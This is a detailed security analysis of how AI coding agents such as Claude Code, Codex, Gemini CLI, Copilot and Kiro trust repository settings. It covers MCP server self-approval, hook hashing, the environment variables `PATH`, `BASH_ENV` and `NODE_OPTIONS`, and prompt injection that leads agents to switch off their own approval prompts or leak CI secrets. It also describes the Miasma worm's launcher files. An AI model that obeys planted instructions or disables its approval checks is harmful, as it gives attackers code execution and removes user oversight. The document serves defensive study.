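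Which setting is more dangerous depends on the repository. In a hostile one, the MCP approval is worse because the attacker no longer has to persuade the model. In a trustworthy repository, the MCP servers are just the team's tools, but auto-approve mode is still risky because the model can make a mistake or follow hostile instructions from a web page at any point in the session. A strong warning about that mode is reasonable even for code the user trusts. But the trust prompt exists mainly to protect people from hostile repositories, and for those Adversa AI is right that the MCP approval is more dangerous.

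Anthropic has since widened the difference. According to its release notes, Claude Code has ignored `bypassPermissions` as the default mode in a project's settings files since 1 September 2026. A project can still approve its own MCP servers once the user trusts the folder.

### The cost of blocking self-approval

Adversa AI wants Claude Code to ignore MCP approvals in any settings file inside the project, and to ask about each new server with "no" preselected. It says there is no legitimate reason to commit such approvals to a repository. Claude Code's documentation, however, recommends project settings for sharing permissions, hooks and MCP servers with a team. Under the proposal, a new colleague would have to approve the team's servers once, which seems a minor inconvenience.

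The suggested replacement, in which teams would approve shared servers in each developer's user settings, is also risky because those settings apply to every project on the machine. A developer who approved all project servers there would also approve the servers in the next hostile repository. Approving servers by name is safer, but an attacker can copy a popular name.

The proposal to ask about each new server would help only if Claude Code tied each approval to the project and the command that starts the server. If an approval covered only the server's name, an attacker could reuse that name with a different command. Claude Code already saves the user's answers separately for each project, so approving a server in one project doesn't approve it in others.

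Without waiting for Anthropic to change this, employers can forbid self-approval in managed settings, which no file in a repository can override. Individual developers can install the same settings on their own machines. In Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, Adversa's technology chief, Alex Polyakov, says the company seldom sees organisations use this protection. The protection covers only MCP servers, so a project could still run code by other means.

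### Approval of files that don't exist yet

A "yes" also covers changes that other people make later. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes a developer who trusts a harmless project and pulls a new commit months afterwards. The commit changes the command that starts an MCP server, and the agent runs the new command the next time it opens. Mindgard reported this behaviour in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI in February 2026, and all three makers closed the reports without treating the behaviour as a vulnerability.

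Google called the behaviour intended. Anthropic said that trusting a workspace covers its future contents, and that users should rely on pull requests and code review to catch hostile changes. OpenAI also considered the project already trusted and warned that asking again after every change could cause approval fatigue.

Mindgard answers that MCP and hook settings seldom change once a project is running, so developers would see no extra prompts on most days. It also doubts that code review is enough. A reviewer can easily miss one altered word in a pull request that touches forty files, especially if they don't know that the word names a program to run.

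Other products show that asking for approval again is practical. Cursor once tied approval to an MCP server's name, so an attacker could change the command behind a name the user had already approved. Cursor fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-54136, within two weeks of Check Point's disclosure. According to Microsoft's documentation, VS Code asks for confirmation when someone adds an MCP server to a workspace or changes the server's configuration.

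Gemini CLI's trust prompt lists the project's servers when a user first opens the folder, but Mindgard found that the tool loaded later changes without another prompt. An attacker could therefore add a hostile server after the user has seen the list.

### Codex reviews hooks but not servers

OpenAI added a second check for agent hooks to Codex in stages. Datadog Security Labs, which published its tests on 3 August 2026, gives the version number for each stage but not the date. Version 0.122.0 stopped untrusted projects from loading their own hooks and command rules. Version 0.129.0 began recording a hash, or fingerprint, of each command hook's definition and holding back new or altered hooks for review. Version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup.

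Researchers at Datadog Security Labs looked for a way to run code without declaring a hook. In the project's `.codex/config.toml`, they defined an MCP server that used Python to run a script from the repository. The server started as soon as they opened the trusted project, because Codex applied the second review only to hooks. An attacker who could do the same damage with a hook or a server would choose the server.

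The server definition can also set environment variables and name existing ones for Codex to pass to the server. If a developer's session has an access token in a variable with a well-known name, a hostile project's definition could list that variable to obtain the token.

This result undercuts Vaughan's early claim, made on 11 May in *The TrustFall Vulnerability*, that Codex wasn't affected. Vaughan based this partly on Codex having no single setting that approves every project server. Each server needs its own entry, but the attacker writes those entries. Vaughan also noted that Codex ignores the configuration of an untrusted project. This protects users until they trust the project, but TrustFall concerns what happens afterward, and Vaughan's diagram shows the servers starting once the project is trusted.

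Vaughan's other main argument was that Codex runs commands in a sandbox. The sandbox may limit the damage from commands that the agent runs for the model, but Codex itself starts the MCP server. The `core.fsmonitor` flaw had already shown that a process Codex starts directly can run outside the sandbox. Datadog's test showed that the server starts, but not how much of the machine it can access.

### Why the hash misses the script

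The hash covers a hook's definition but not the script it calls. If the definition has Codex run `check.py` with Python, an attacker can rewrite that file, and Codex will run the new code under the old approval.

Mindgard proposes a wider check. When the user trusts a project, the agent would hash its configuration files and any files they refer to, including hook scripts. It would recompute the hashes at the start of each session. If anything had changed, it would show the user the old and new text and who committed the change, then wait for approval. According to Mindgard, Codex already computes a fingerprint of the project's configuration but doesn't use it to withdraw trust.

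This would catch a rewritten `check.py`, but the script might load other files from the repository or download code when it runs. Many MCP servers also start through a package manager that fetches the program from a public registry, so the program can change even if the repository doesn't. To track all these dependencies, an agent would have to hash much of the project and ask for approval again after many ordinary commits. OpenAI's concern about fatigue is more persuasive for this broader check. Checking only the configuration and the scripts it names directly would leave gaps, but it would catch the simplest attacks without many extra prompts.

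### Why a list of forbidden variables stays incomplete

Datadog Security Labs used a project setting to change `PATH` so that when Claude Code called git at startup, it ran a script from the repository. Blocking `PATH` in project settings would stop this attack, but not similar attacks that use other environment variables. `BASH_ENV` names a file that the Bash shell reads when it starts running a script. `NODE_OPTIONS` can make the JavaScript runtime Node.js load extra code, and `PYTHONPATH` adds folders where Python looks for modules. Each of these takes effect the next time the relevant program runs, which may be some time after the session opens.

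A longer list would still be incomplete because any program can define what a variable means. For example, a company's build tool might read the location of its plugins from a variable that Anthropic's developers have never heard of and so can't list. An attacker who knows the company's tools can still use that variable.

Anthropic has nevertheless kept adding restrictions. According to Claude Code's release notes, the company stopped project settings from choosing the program's configuration and temporary folders on 28 August 2026. On 24 September it blocked variables that turn on the export of monitoring data, capture its content or choose where to send it. On 29 September it blocked several variables that point to Windows system folders. These changes reduce the number of easy attacks, but the steady additions illustrate the problem Datadog Security Labs describes.

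A list of permitted variables would be safer, since Claude Code would ignore anything its developers had not considered. Teams would lose some flexibility, because projects often need variables of their own. Claude Code could still let a user approve those individually.

On 9 November, Anthropic also changed how Claude Code on Windows looks for programs such as git. It now skips `PATH` entries that are relative to the current folder. Datadog's example used such an entry, so the same setting should no longer work on Windows. An attacker could still try a full path, but would have to guess where the victim keeps the project. The change doesn't cover Mac or Linux, and Datadog's fake git was a Unix shell script.

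### Changes since May 2026

Claude Code's release notes list several other changes relevant to TrustFall, most of which concern what can happen before the user agrees. One affected `claude mcp list` and `claude mcp get`, which show a project's MCP servers and check that they work, starting any local servers to do so. Until 29 June 2026, a developer who ran either command in a freshly cloned project could start a server that the repository had approved for itself, without seeing the trust prompt. Starting a server this way crossed the boundary set by Anthropic's own rule.

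According to Claude Code's documentation, before version 2.1.207, from the summer of 2026, these two commands still accepted approvals from `.claude/settings.local.json`, the developer's personal settings file for a project, in an untrusted folder if git didn't track the file, so someone could have delivered a hostile copy in a zip archive. The commands now wait for the user to trust the folder, except in the user's own configuration folder.

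On 22 July, Anthropic also began naming the repository's top folder in trust prompts, so a developer who opens a subfolder can see that "yes" covers the whole project. Since 20 August, Claude Code has also required the folder to be trusted before it runs a project's command for generating an MCP server's login headers, or starts servers defined in the project's files for specialised agents. Both requirements also apply in headless mode.

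Four days after publication, Vaughan had found no public statement from the other makers, Google, Cursor and GitHub. They may not have had advance notice. Adversa AI says on its research page that it reports every finding to the affected vendor first. But according to its article, it tested the other three agents only after Anthropic had replied, and then decided that reporting to individual vendors no longer made sense for a convention they all shared.

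## Project settings that switch off approval prompts

Some project settings remove the approval prompt that would otherwise appear before the agent acts. Unlike the MCP servers in TrustFall, which ran the attacker's own program, these settings don't start a program. An allow rule removes the prompt for chosen actions. Auto-approve mode, set with `bypassPermissions` in Claude Code or `--yolo` in Gemini CLI, removes it for almost all actions.

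### Copilot could turn off its own prompts

In mid-2025, GitHub Copilot's agent could create and change files in a VS Code workspace without asking the developer, and it saved each edit to disk immediately. *GitHub Copilot*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes a way to exploit this through the setting `chat.tools.autoApprove`. Changing it to `true` in the project's `.vscode/settings.json` turned off every confirmation, including those for shell commands. The feature was experimental, but the standard version of VS Code included it.

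The attack began when the agent read content, such as a source file, web page or GitHub issue, that contained hostile instructions to add the setting. Copilot switched to auto-approve mode as soon as the settings file changed, so it carried out the next instruction, to run a command, without a prompt. Instructions written in invisible characters also worked several times, but unreliably, partly because models often refused to follow them.

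Copilot asked for approval before running a shell command but not before editing a file, so it could turn off the prompts by editing the settings file that controlled them.

The author reported the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, on 29 June 2025. Microsoft was already tracking it, and at least two other researchers had found it too. Microsoft released a fix on 12 August. The flaw's official record, reproduced by GCVE (2025), rates the severity at 7.8 and lists Visual Studio 2022 as affected from version 17.14.0 and fixed in 17.14.12. The blog demonstrated the attack in VS Code, which is a different product, so VS Code users can't learn from the record which version they need. CISA marked exploitation as "none" in August 2025. By June 2026, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System put the chance of exploitation at 12 per cent, higher than for about 94 per cent of the flaws it covers.

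### A setting that skipped the trust prompt

In CVE-2026-33068, a setting already in the repository removed Claude Code's trust prompt as well as its approval prompts. According to Anthropic's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-MMGP-WC2J-QCV7* (2026), Claude Code read the permission mode from its settings files, including the repository's own `.claude/settings.json`, before deciding whether to show the trust prompt. If the repository's file made `bypassPermissions` the default mode, Claude Code silently skipped the trust prompt when someone first opened the folder.

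Skipping the prompt may have made sense for the mode's intended users. Anthropic recommends the mode only in isolated environments such as containers, where a developer who has asked for no interruptions may not want one at startup. But it was a mistake to allow the prompt to be skipped through the repository's own settings.

Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.53 and published the advisory on 19 March 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) gives a severity of 7.7. The model still had to act before any damage was done, but the same repository could include a hostile `CLAUDE.md` with instructions for it to follow.

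### What Claude Code does with the setting now

Published accounts differ on whether a project can still request `bypassPermissions`. Adversa AI's TrustFall article lists version 2.1.53 as the patch that blocked the setting in project files, but elsewhere says Claude Code accepts it after a red warning. The second description matches what Adversa saw in its May 2026 test.

According to Anthropic's documentation as of late November 2026, `bypassPermissions` has no effect in `.claude/settings.json` or `.claude/settings.local.json`. The session instead starts in Manual mode, where Claude Code asks before most edits, shell commands and network requests. Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.252 to v2.1.258 Key Updates*, links the change to version 2.1.257, released on 1 September.

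| Claude Code version | Effect of `bypassPermissions` in a project's settings |
|---|---|
| Before 2.1.53 | Skipped the trust prompt and turned off approval prompts |
| 2.1.129, tested in May 2026 | Trust prompt, then a red warning with "No, exit" preselected |
| 2.1.257 and later | None; the session starts in Manual mode |

Anthropic has responded in two ways, by asking the user again with refusal preselected and by ignoring the setting. Once a user accepts the red warning, Claude Code records the acceptance in the user's settings and does not show the warning in later sessions. If it already worked this way in May, a developer who had accepted the warning for their own project would not have seen it when a hostile repository requested the same mode.

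Ignoring the setting also protects that developer and causes little inconvenience, since anyone who wants the mode can still choose it in their user settings or on the command line. Employers can disable the mode altogether with `disableBypassPermissionsMode`.

Claude Code also ignores project settings that turn on auto mode, in which a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Since version 2.1.283, most interactive sessions have started in auto mode by default, so users now see more approval prompts in a project that sets `bypassPermissions` than in one that sets no mode.

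Project settings can still turn on other modes. A repository can start a terminal session in `acceptEdits` mode, where Claude Code edits files and runs commands such as `rm`, `mv` and `sed` in the project without asking.

### Why a rule about startup is not enough

Checking the repository's settings at startup would not have stopped the Copilot attack, because the agent added the dangerous setting during the session.

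| | Setting committed to the repository | Setting written by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Example | CVE-2026-33068 | CVE-2025-53773 |
| What the attacker must control | The project's settings file | Any text the model reads and follows |
| When the setting appears | Before the session starts | During the session |
| Effect of ignoring it in project files | Stops the attack | Stops it only if the agent can't change the user's own settings |
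| Effect of write protection | None, as the setting is already there | Stops the attack if it covers the right files |

The two routes can also combine. If a developer commits a settings file that the agent has altered, colleagues receive the setting with their next pull.

### Kiro's repeated write flaws

Opening a malicious project folder in Amazon's editor Kiro could run code. *Arbitrary code execution via crafted project files in Kiro IDE* (2026), published by Amazon's cloud division AWS, covers this flaw, CVE-2026-4295. AWS fixed it in Kiro version 0.8.0.

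Kiro's other flaws arose because its agent could write to sensitive files. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* reports that Kiro kept its list of trusted shell commands in `.vscode/settings.json`, which the agent could edit without approval. Hostile text could lead the agent to add a wildcard that covered every command. AWS (2025) acknowledged that attackers could run code through Kiro's editor or MCP settings. Version 0.1.42, released on 1 August 2025, asked for confirmation of these actions, but only in Supervised mode. AWS's bulletin describes no such protection for Autopilot, the other mode.

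Similar attacks still worked in 2026. One used the planted `tasks.json`. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) attributes that attack to weak restrictions in Kiro's file-writing tool. In July, Intezer (2026) described another, in which hidden instructions in web content got Kiro to write a new server into `~/.kiro/settings/mcp.json`, reload the file and start the server. This worked with Kiro's default settings and without the user's approval.

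That file is in the user's home folder, so Kiro could have ignored every project setting and still run the attacker's program. Write protection therefore has to cover the user's own settings as well as the project's.

Smith (2026), in *AWS Kiro Flaw Turned Hidden Web Text Into Code Execution*, reports that Intezer and its partner Kodem Security confirmed the attack in Kiro versions 0.9.2 and 0.10.16 and verified the fix in 0.11.130. AWS did not assign a CVE number. The flaw isn't necessarily a regression, because the 2025 fix applied only to Supervised mode.

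### Which files to protect

Embrace The Red recommends that a person approve every file change before the agent makes it. This would have stopped the Copilot attack if the developer had noticed the altered setting. But an agent may edit dozens of files for one request, so approving each one would add to approval fatigue.

Claude Code asks for approval before writing to protected paths. Anthropic (2026) explains that since version 2.1.160, from June 2026, it has asked before changing shell startup files and the configuration of several build tools, even in `acceptEdits` mode. By November, the protected paths also included `.git`, `.vscode`, `.claude` and `.mcp.json`. An allow rule in a settings file can't approve these writes in advance, so a repository can't give the agent permission to edit `.claude`.

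The protection doesn't apply in `bypassPermissions` mode. In auto mode, the classifier usually decides whether to allow the write. Claude Code leaves the contents of files and web pages out of its requests to the classifier, which keeps most hostile text away. But it includes `CLAUDE.md`, and in a hostile repository the attacker writes that file. A user can also weaken the protection by accident, since the prompt for an edit in `.claude` can offer to allow all further edits there until the session ends.

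The list of protected folders also has to include other products' settings. Embrace The Red warns that developers often use several agents on one project, so one agent could loosen another's restrictions. Anthropic's published list includes `.vscode` but not `.codex`, `.cursor` or `.kiro`. In `acceptEdits` mode, Claude Code could therefore add an MCP server to a project's `.codex/config.toml` without an approval prompt, and Codex might start that server the next time someone opened the trusted project.

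A symbolic link can make one path lead to another, so checking a file's name is not enough. In an attack that Adversa AI calls SymJack, the agent makes what looks like an ordinary file copy, but a link redirects it into the settings. According to its documentation, Claude Code checks where each path leads and asks for approval if an innocent-looking path resolves to a protected one.

### Allow rules wait for the model

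Claude Code reads allow rules from the `permissions.allow` setting, where an entry can name a shell command, a type of file edit or a tool from an MCP server. According to Claude Code's documentation, rules that forbid an action or require a prompt take priority over allow rules, whichever settings file they come from. A repository's allow rule therefore can't override a developer's own rule forbidding the same command.

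An allow rule takes effect only when the model chooses the action it covers. If a project allows `npm test`, which runs its tests, the model still has to call that command, and it may never do so in a session where the user only wants an explanation of the code. If a hostile project defines an MCP server and also allows one of its tools, the server starts without any action by the model, and the allow rule matters only if the model later calls that tool.

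Adversa AI says defenders should treat allow rules as an equally serious danger. The possible damage is similar, though the attack is less likely to work.

An attack is more likely to succeed if the project settings allow a command the model is likely to run anyway. Coding agents often run a project's tests after changing the code, and the repository defines what `npm test` runs. The model doesn't have to follow any hostile instruction, and the command looks routine.

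Wildcards can also make a rule broader than it looks. `Bash(git * main)` seems to cover git commands on the main branch, but the asterisk also matches git's `-c` option, which can make git run a program named in the command. Claude Code now warns at startup about allow rules like this.

Adversa AI wants Claude Code to ignore allow rules in project files, as it now ignores `bypassPermissions`. Claude Code instead applies them only after the user trusts the folder, and as of November 2026 the trust prompt lists them. The list lets a user spot a rule that allows every shell command, but a user who sees `npm test` still doesn't know what the script does. Until the user trusts the folder, Claude Code doesn't run git to check whether `.claude/settings.local.json` is tracked, so it also holds back the rules in a copy that arrives in an archive.

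In auto mode, Claude Code also suspends the broadest allow rules, such as those for all shell commands or any Python command, and leaves those actions to the classifier. Narrow rules, such as one for `npm test`, still apply.

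## Gemini CLI and build servers: when nobody is there to ask

On a build server, no one can answer a trust or approval prompt. An agent there runs in headless mode, so its makers have to decide in advance what it does with a project's settings. Until April 2026, Google's Gemini CLI accepted them. Google's advisory on the problem, GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g, has the maximum severity score of 10.0.

### A code reviewer with access to secrets

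Many projects use GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. A workflow file in the repository lists the jobs and the events that start them, such as a new pull request or a comment. Microsoft (2026) points out that developers built these workflows for predictable tasks such as running tests, but an agent may treat the text it reads as instructions.

Agents often review pull requests by reading the changes, description and comments, then posting feedback. According to Microsoft, the machine running the agent may also hold cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages, keys for other services and the `GITHUB_TOKEN`, which gives a job access to the repository. If the pull request comes from a stranger, their project settings can end up on the same machine as those secrets.

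### Automatic trust

The advisory, which OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026) reproduces, appeared on 24 April 2026 and covers two separate flaws. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* links the advisory to CVE-2026-12537.

Elad Meged of Novee found the first flaw. In headless mode, Gemini CLI automatically trusted the folder it was in and loaded the folder's configuration and environment variables. An attacker who put hostile variables in the project's `.gemini` folder could run code on the build server without the model doing anything.

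Google's developers had deliberately made headless mode skip the trust check. In February, *fix(core): improve headless mode detection for flags and query args* (galz10, 2026) widened the exemption because running Gemini CLI with a prompt on the command line still stopped with trust errors. Google's automated code review raised no security objection and suggested only a tidier version of one function.

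The same reviewer reached a different conclusion when it reviewed a copy of the change for a preview release. In GitHub's *fix(patch): cherry-pick 08e8eea to release/v0.29.0-preview.1-pr-18855* (2026), it called the change "a critical security bypass" that could let a folder's hooks and environment variables take effect. A developer merged the copy the same day. The next day, a commit stopped treating `--yolo` as a sign of headless mode, but the automatic trust remained for another ten weeks.

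### The command list that `--yolo` ignored

A build server needs something like `--yolo`, Gemini CLI's auto-approve mode, because a job that stops to ask for approval will never finish. A maintainer can limit the agent by listing permitted commands in the user's own settings. But under `--yolo`, Gemini CLI ignored the details of that list, so an entry meant to permit only `echo`, which prints text, permitted every shell command.

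An attacker could exploit this without putting any file in the repository. *My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a workflow that Google used to label new issues. Anyone could start it by opening an issue. Lisichkin, who works for Pillar Security, tested it on Google's draco repository. Instructions in an issue led the agent to publish the job's environment variables, including the project's Gemini API key, in that issue. Google contained the leak in less than a day.

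Google ran the same workflow on Gemini CLI's own repository. It had kept the `GITHUB_TOKEN` out of the agent's environment, but an earlier step that checked out the code had saved the token in `.git/config`, where the agent could read it. Lisichkin found that an attacker who stole this token could use it to start a second workflow, choose the code that workflow ran and obtain another token that could write to the repository. The attacker could then have changed the code Google ships to Gemini CLI's users.

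Pillar tested this longer attack on copies of the two workflows, after relaxing the agent's instructions. The test therefore shows how far an attacker could get once the model obeys hostile text, but not how easily the model would obey it.

The 10.0 severity score covers both flaws together and is based on an attacker who needs no special access and no help from anyone else. That score is right for a workflow that starts whenever a stranger opens an issue or a pull request, but too high for one that a maintainer has to start.

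### The fix and its cost

According to the advisory, since version 0.39.1 Gemini CLI in headless mode loads a project's settings and `.env` files only if someone has explicitly trusted the folder. It also enforces the detailed command list under `--yolo`. The advisory lists the GitHub Action, the packaged version for workflows, as fixed in 0.1.22. The action installs the latest Gemini CLI by default, so most workflows received the fix automatically. Workflows that name an older version in `gemini_cli_version` still need an update.

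The update could also break workflows that nobody had changed. Some depended on project settings that no longer loaded. Others used commands that had never been on the permitted list, and Google warned that these could fail silently. For example, a review job might lose the tools it needed for a proper check but still finish and post a comment. The team would then have less protection than before and would see no error message.

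According to Gemini CLI's *Trusted Folders* documentation as of August 2026, headless Gemini CLI stops with an error in an untrusted folder, but only if the Trusted Folders feature is on, and it is off by default. The advisory doesn't mention that the feature must be on. Maintainers who rely on the protection should test it on a harmless project with a setting that has a visible effect.

Google kept working on the trust check after April. Releasebot's *Gemini CLI Updates & Release Notes* lists a change in version 0.59.0, from late summer 2026, that made the check "fail-closed", meaning that Gemini CLI treats a folder as untrusted if the check goes wrong. The same change filters out MCP servers in restricted mode. Version 0.64.0, released on 14 October, corrected how the result of the check reaches headless mode. It is unclear from the notes whether anyone could have exploited the earlier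 behaviour, but these changes are a good reason to upgrade from 0.39.1.

In June 2026, Google stopped serving Gemini CLI to free users and individual subscribers and directed them to a new product, Antigravity CLI. Google still supports Gemini CLI for business licences and paid API keys (Google, 2026), so some build servers will keep using it.

### The variable that restores trust

A maintainer can restore the old behaviour by setting `GEMINI_TRUST_WORKSPACE` to "true" in the workflow. Google recommends this to projects that process only trusted input. Projects that process untrusted input should secure the workflow and then set the variable.

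Google's pages give two names for the variable. The advisory and the example workflows use `GEMINI_TRUST_WORKSPACE`, but the documentation and Gemini CLI's *Gemini-CLI Specific GitHub Actions (GHA) Trust Guidance* use `GEMINI_CLI_TRUST_WORKSPACE`. It isn't clear whether both work. If a maintainer picks a name that doesn't work, the folder stays untrusted, which is safer than trusting it by mistake.

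The guidance recommends giving the job few permissions, restricting the agent to tools for reading and searching files, and having a maintainer start each review. These steps limit what hostile text can make the model do. The tool restrictions do little against a hostile settings file, because Gemini CLI applies the file's environment variables itself.

Google tells maintainers to decide whether their input is trusted, but the variable controls whether Gemini CLI trusts the folder. A workflow that labels issues reads text from strangers, but its folder normally contains the project's own code, so with the variable set, Gemini CLI loads only settings that the maintainers have already accepted. If a workflow checks out a stranger's pull request, the folder contains the stranger's settings, and Gemini CLI loads those. Securing the workflow first, as Google advises, doesn't remove that danger.

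GitHub's *Modernize example workflows for trust and security* records that Google added the variable to all its example workflows, including those for untrusted issues. The examples probably need it because they keep their prompts in command files, which Gemini CLI doesn't load from an untrusted folder. In the same change, Google replaced most of the permitted shell commands with a tool that only reads files. It also stopped at least two workflows from saving the GitHub token to disk, where, as Lisichkin notes, any tool that can read files can find it.

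### Claude Code's GitHub Action

On a build server, Adversa AI's TrustFall attack doesn't even need a keypress, because Anthropic's GitHub Action starts Claude Code without a terminal to show the trust prompt in. The action also approved every MCP server in the project, so an attacker needed only a hostile `.mcp.json`. When Adversa AI tried this in its own repository, the MCP server sent out the job's environment variables, including a planted fake secret, within seconds of the workflow starting.

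Adversa published this in May 2026 without saying which version of the action it tested. Anthropic had already released a fix in March because Tenable, a security company, had reported the problem. HackerOne, which handles Anthropic's reports, at first classed the problem as a configuration issue, according to Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026). Tenable objected, and Anthropic reopened the report the same day, rated it low and later raised the rating to medium.

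OSV's *Claude Code Action* (2026) and NVD's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail* list 1.0.74 as the first version that fixes the flaw, CVE-2026-47751, but Tenable lists 1.0.78, so 1.0.78 is the safer minimum. Adversa advises pinning the action to an exact commit, which protects a project if someone later tampers with the action. But a project pinned to a commit from before the fix stays vulnerable.

Google made Gemini CLI wait for explicit trust, while Anthropic's GitHub action for Claude Code takes the agent's settings from the base branch, the branch that the pull request would change. According to the code on GitHub, the action deletes `.claude`, `.mcp.json` and three other configuration paths from the checked-out pull request before Claude Code starts, then restores them from the base branch. If a file doesn't exist there, it stays deleted.

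This avoids the need for a list of dangerous settings. According to a comment in the code, headless Claude Code would otherwise run the project's agent hooks, set its environment variables and run its script for fetching an API key. The team keeps its usual tools because its own reviewed settings still apply. The main drawback is that the action can't test a pull request's changes to those settings. It may also accidentally undo those changes if Claude later commits everything in the folder.

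The March list did not include `CLAUDE.md`, so a stranger's instruction file could still reach the model. The restoration also runs only when the action detects that it is working on a pull request.

Anthropic's flaw has a severity score of 5.3 and Google's has 10.0, although both let a stranger's configuration run code in an environment that holds a project's secrets. The gap is partly due to the scores using different versions of CVSS. Anthropic's score also reflects that the attacker needs some access and that other conditions must be met. Anthropic's action normally runs only for people who can write to the repository, so a stranger usually has to wait for one of them to start it.

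Anthropic's *Security*, the action's documentation as of June 2026, lists ways to weaken that rule. `allowed_non_write_users` lets named outsiders, or everyone, start the action. Setting `allowed_bots` to `*` lets any automated GitHub account start it, and on a public repository that can include an attacker's account. Anthropic also publishes a simpler component, `claude-code-base-action`, which neither checks who started it nor restores the settings. Anthropic's description makes the caller responsible for ensuring that the folder and the prompt are trusted.

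### A pull request from a fork

Suppose a stranger forks a public project on GitHub, which copies it to their own account. They correct a spelling mistake, add a hostile settings file for the project's agent, and open a pull request. The outcome depends on which event starts the review, which files the workflow checks out, and which secrets it has access to.

| Event that starts the review | Files in the agent's folder | Secrets on the machine | Can the stranger's settings load? |
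|---|---|---|---|
| `pull_request` | The project with the stranger's changes | None, and a read-only token | Yes, but there is little to steal |
| `pull_request_target`, normal checkout | The project's own | Yes | No, they aren't in the folder |
| `pull_request_target`, fork checked out | The stranger's | Yes | Yes, if the agent accepts them |
| A maintainer's comment, fork checked out | The stranger's | Yes | Yes, if the agent accepts them |

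The first arrangement is generally safe, according to Apache's *Important Security Information for GitHub Actions*, because GitHub withholds the project's secrets from a fork's pull request. But the key for the language model is normally one of those secrets, so the agent can't run without it. This gives maintainers a reason to choose an event that provides secrets.

GitHub designed `pull_request_target` for jobs that need secrets. It takes the workflow file from the project's default branch, so whoever opened the pull request can't rewrite the job. With a normal checkout, the agent can still read the proposed changes through GitHub, where the hostile settings file is only text.

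The danger also comes from checking out the fork. According to GitHub's documentation, the checkout alone runs nothing, and the attack succeeds when a later step runs something from the folder, such as the project's tests. A coding agent can be that step even if the workflow contains no build or test command. A maintainer who sees only "review this pull request" in the workflow may not realise that the workflow can run the stranger's code.

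Gemini CLI versions before 0.39.1 would load the stranger's settings in this third arrangement. Later versions still do if the maintainer has set the trust variable. Claude Code's action would normally refuse to start, because the stranger doesn't have write access to the repository.

The fourth arrangement gets around that refusal. A maintainer sees what looks like a harmless spelling correction and comments to ask Claude to review it. The maintainer passes the action's access check, but the files come from the stranger. Before the March fix, the action would then have started any MCP server defined in those files. It now restores the project's own settings first.

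Some projects may have escaped this attack only because of an unrelated bug. stakeswky (2026), in *fix*, reported that the action failed when someone called it on a fork's pull request, because it looked for the fork's branch in the wrong repository. Anthropic accepted a correction on 15 April 2026, three weeks after Tenable confirmed the security fix. A project that pins the action to an old version might lack both the correction and the security fix.

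GitHub has since made the third arrangement harder to set up. Version 7 of its standard checkout step, released on 18 June 2026, blocks fetching a fork's code under `pull_request_target`. GitHub (2026) planned to extend this to older supported versions on 16 July, but workflows pinned to an exact release would not get the change. The block doesn't cover reviews that start from a comment, or workflows that fetch the code with their own git commands. Maintainers can also turn it off with the `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` option.

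For projects that need an untrusted pull request's files on disk, Anthropic recommends checking out the project's own code at the top of the workspace and the pull request in a subfolder. The agent then starts with the maintainers' settings and can still read the proposed code. This would also work for other agents, as long as they don't load settings from subfolders.

Maintainers can also limit what an attack could steal. An agent that only comments on code doesn't need cloud credentials or a token for publishing packages, so those can stay in a separate job that never handles outsiders' files. Adversa also suggests a check that blocks any pull request adding or changing `.mcp.json` until a person has reviewed it. If a project ran Claude Code on outsiders' code before taking such precautions, Adversa advises replacing every credential the job could reach, because a hostile server may leave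 no trace in Claude's logs.

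## Miasma and the fake job interviews: attacks on real developers

On 3 June 2026 an attacker used a stolen token to push a commit to mantine-datatable, a public JavaScript project with about 1,200 stars on GitHub. The token had write access to the repository, so the attacker didn't need to open a pull request. The commit set up Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and VS Code to start the same credential-stealing program. Researchers had demonstrated similar tricks by opening the Calculator on their own machines, but this attacker was spreading what security companies call Miasma, a worm that copies itself from one victim to the next.

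### One program, five triggers

SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes the commit file by file. The commit was titled as an update to the project's dependencies but changed none of them. Of the six files it touched, one was the program, a 4.3 MB script named `.github/setup.js`, and the other five were there to start it.

| File | When it takes effect | What starts the program |
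|---|---|---|
| `.claude/settings.json` | A Claude Code session starts | An agent hook, directly |
| `.gemini/settings.json` | A Gemini CLI session starts | An agent hook, directly |
| `.vscode/tasks.json` | Someone opens the folder in VS Code | A folder-open task, directly |
| `package.json` | A person or build server runs the project's tests | The test command, directly |
| `.cursor/rules/setup.mdc` | Cursor's agent loads the project's rules | The model, if it follows the instruction |

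The Cursor file contains only text, which describes running the script as a required setup step. The model might ignore it, and Cursor might show an approval prompt before running the command. But Cursor users weren't necessarily safer than the others, because the folder-open task meant for VS Code might also have started the worm in Cursor, without a trust prompt.

SafeDep wrote that opening the project in VS Code, or starting Claude Code in it, would run the program "with no further interaction", which is too strong for a fresh clone. In its 6 June post on configuration files, SafeDep added that such commands usually run only after a one-time trust prompt, which it says developers click through without reading. An up-to-date copy of VS Code wouldn't have run the task unless the user had turned automatic tasks back on.

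The script contained an encrypted copy of the worm, which it decrypted and ran with Bun, a program for running JavaScript. If the machine didn't have Bun, the script downloaded it. The script was too large for GitHub's code search, which skips files above roughly 384 KB, so researchers could find infected projects only by searching for the small files that launched it. In some other repositories, the attacker also added launchers for Composer and Bundler, the package managers for PHP and Ruby.

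### A token that outlived two computers

The commit reached five of the same maintainer's repositories within 49 seconds, so a script almost certainly pushed it. SafeDep also found a public GitHub repository of the kind the worm uses to store stolen credentials, created about 25 seconds before the first push. The worm apparently uploads the credentials and then uses the victim's token to infect every repository the token can write to.

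The maintainer, Ionut-Cristian Florescu, couldn't remove the files because GitHub suspended his account on the morning of 4 June and didn't restore it until four days later. The worm stayed online in the meantime. According to *Miasma worm, Part 2* (Florescu, 2026), GitHub's support staff then found in their logs that the attacker had used a token Florescu created on 17 January for GitHub's command-line tool. Two-factor authentication didn't stop the attacker, because it protects logins and a token works without a login.

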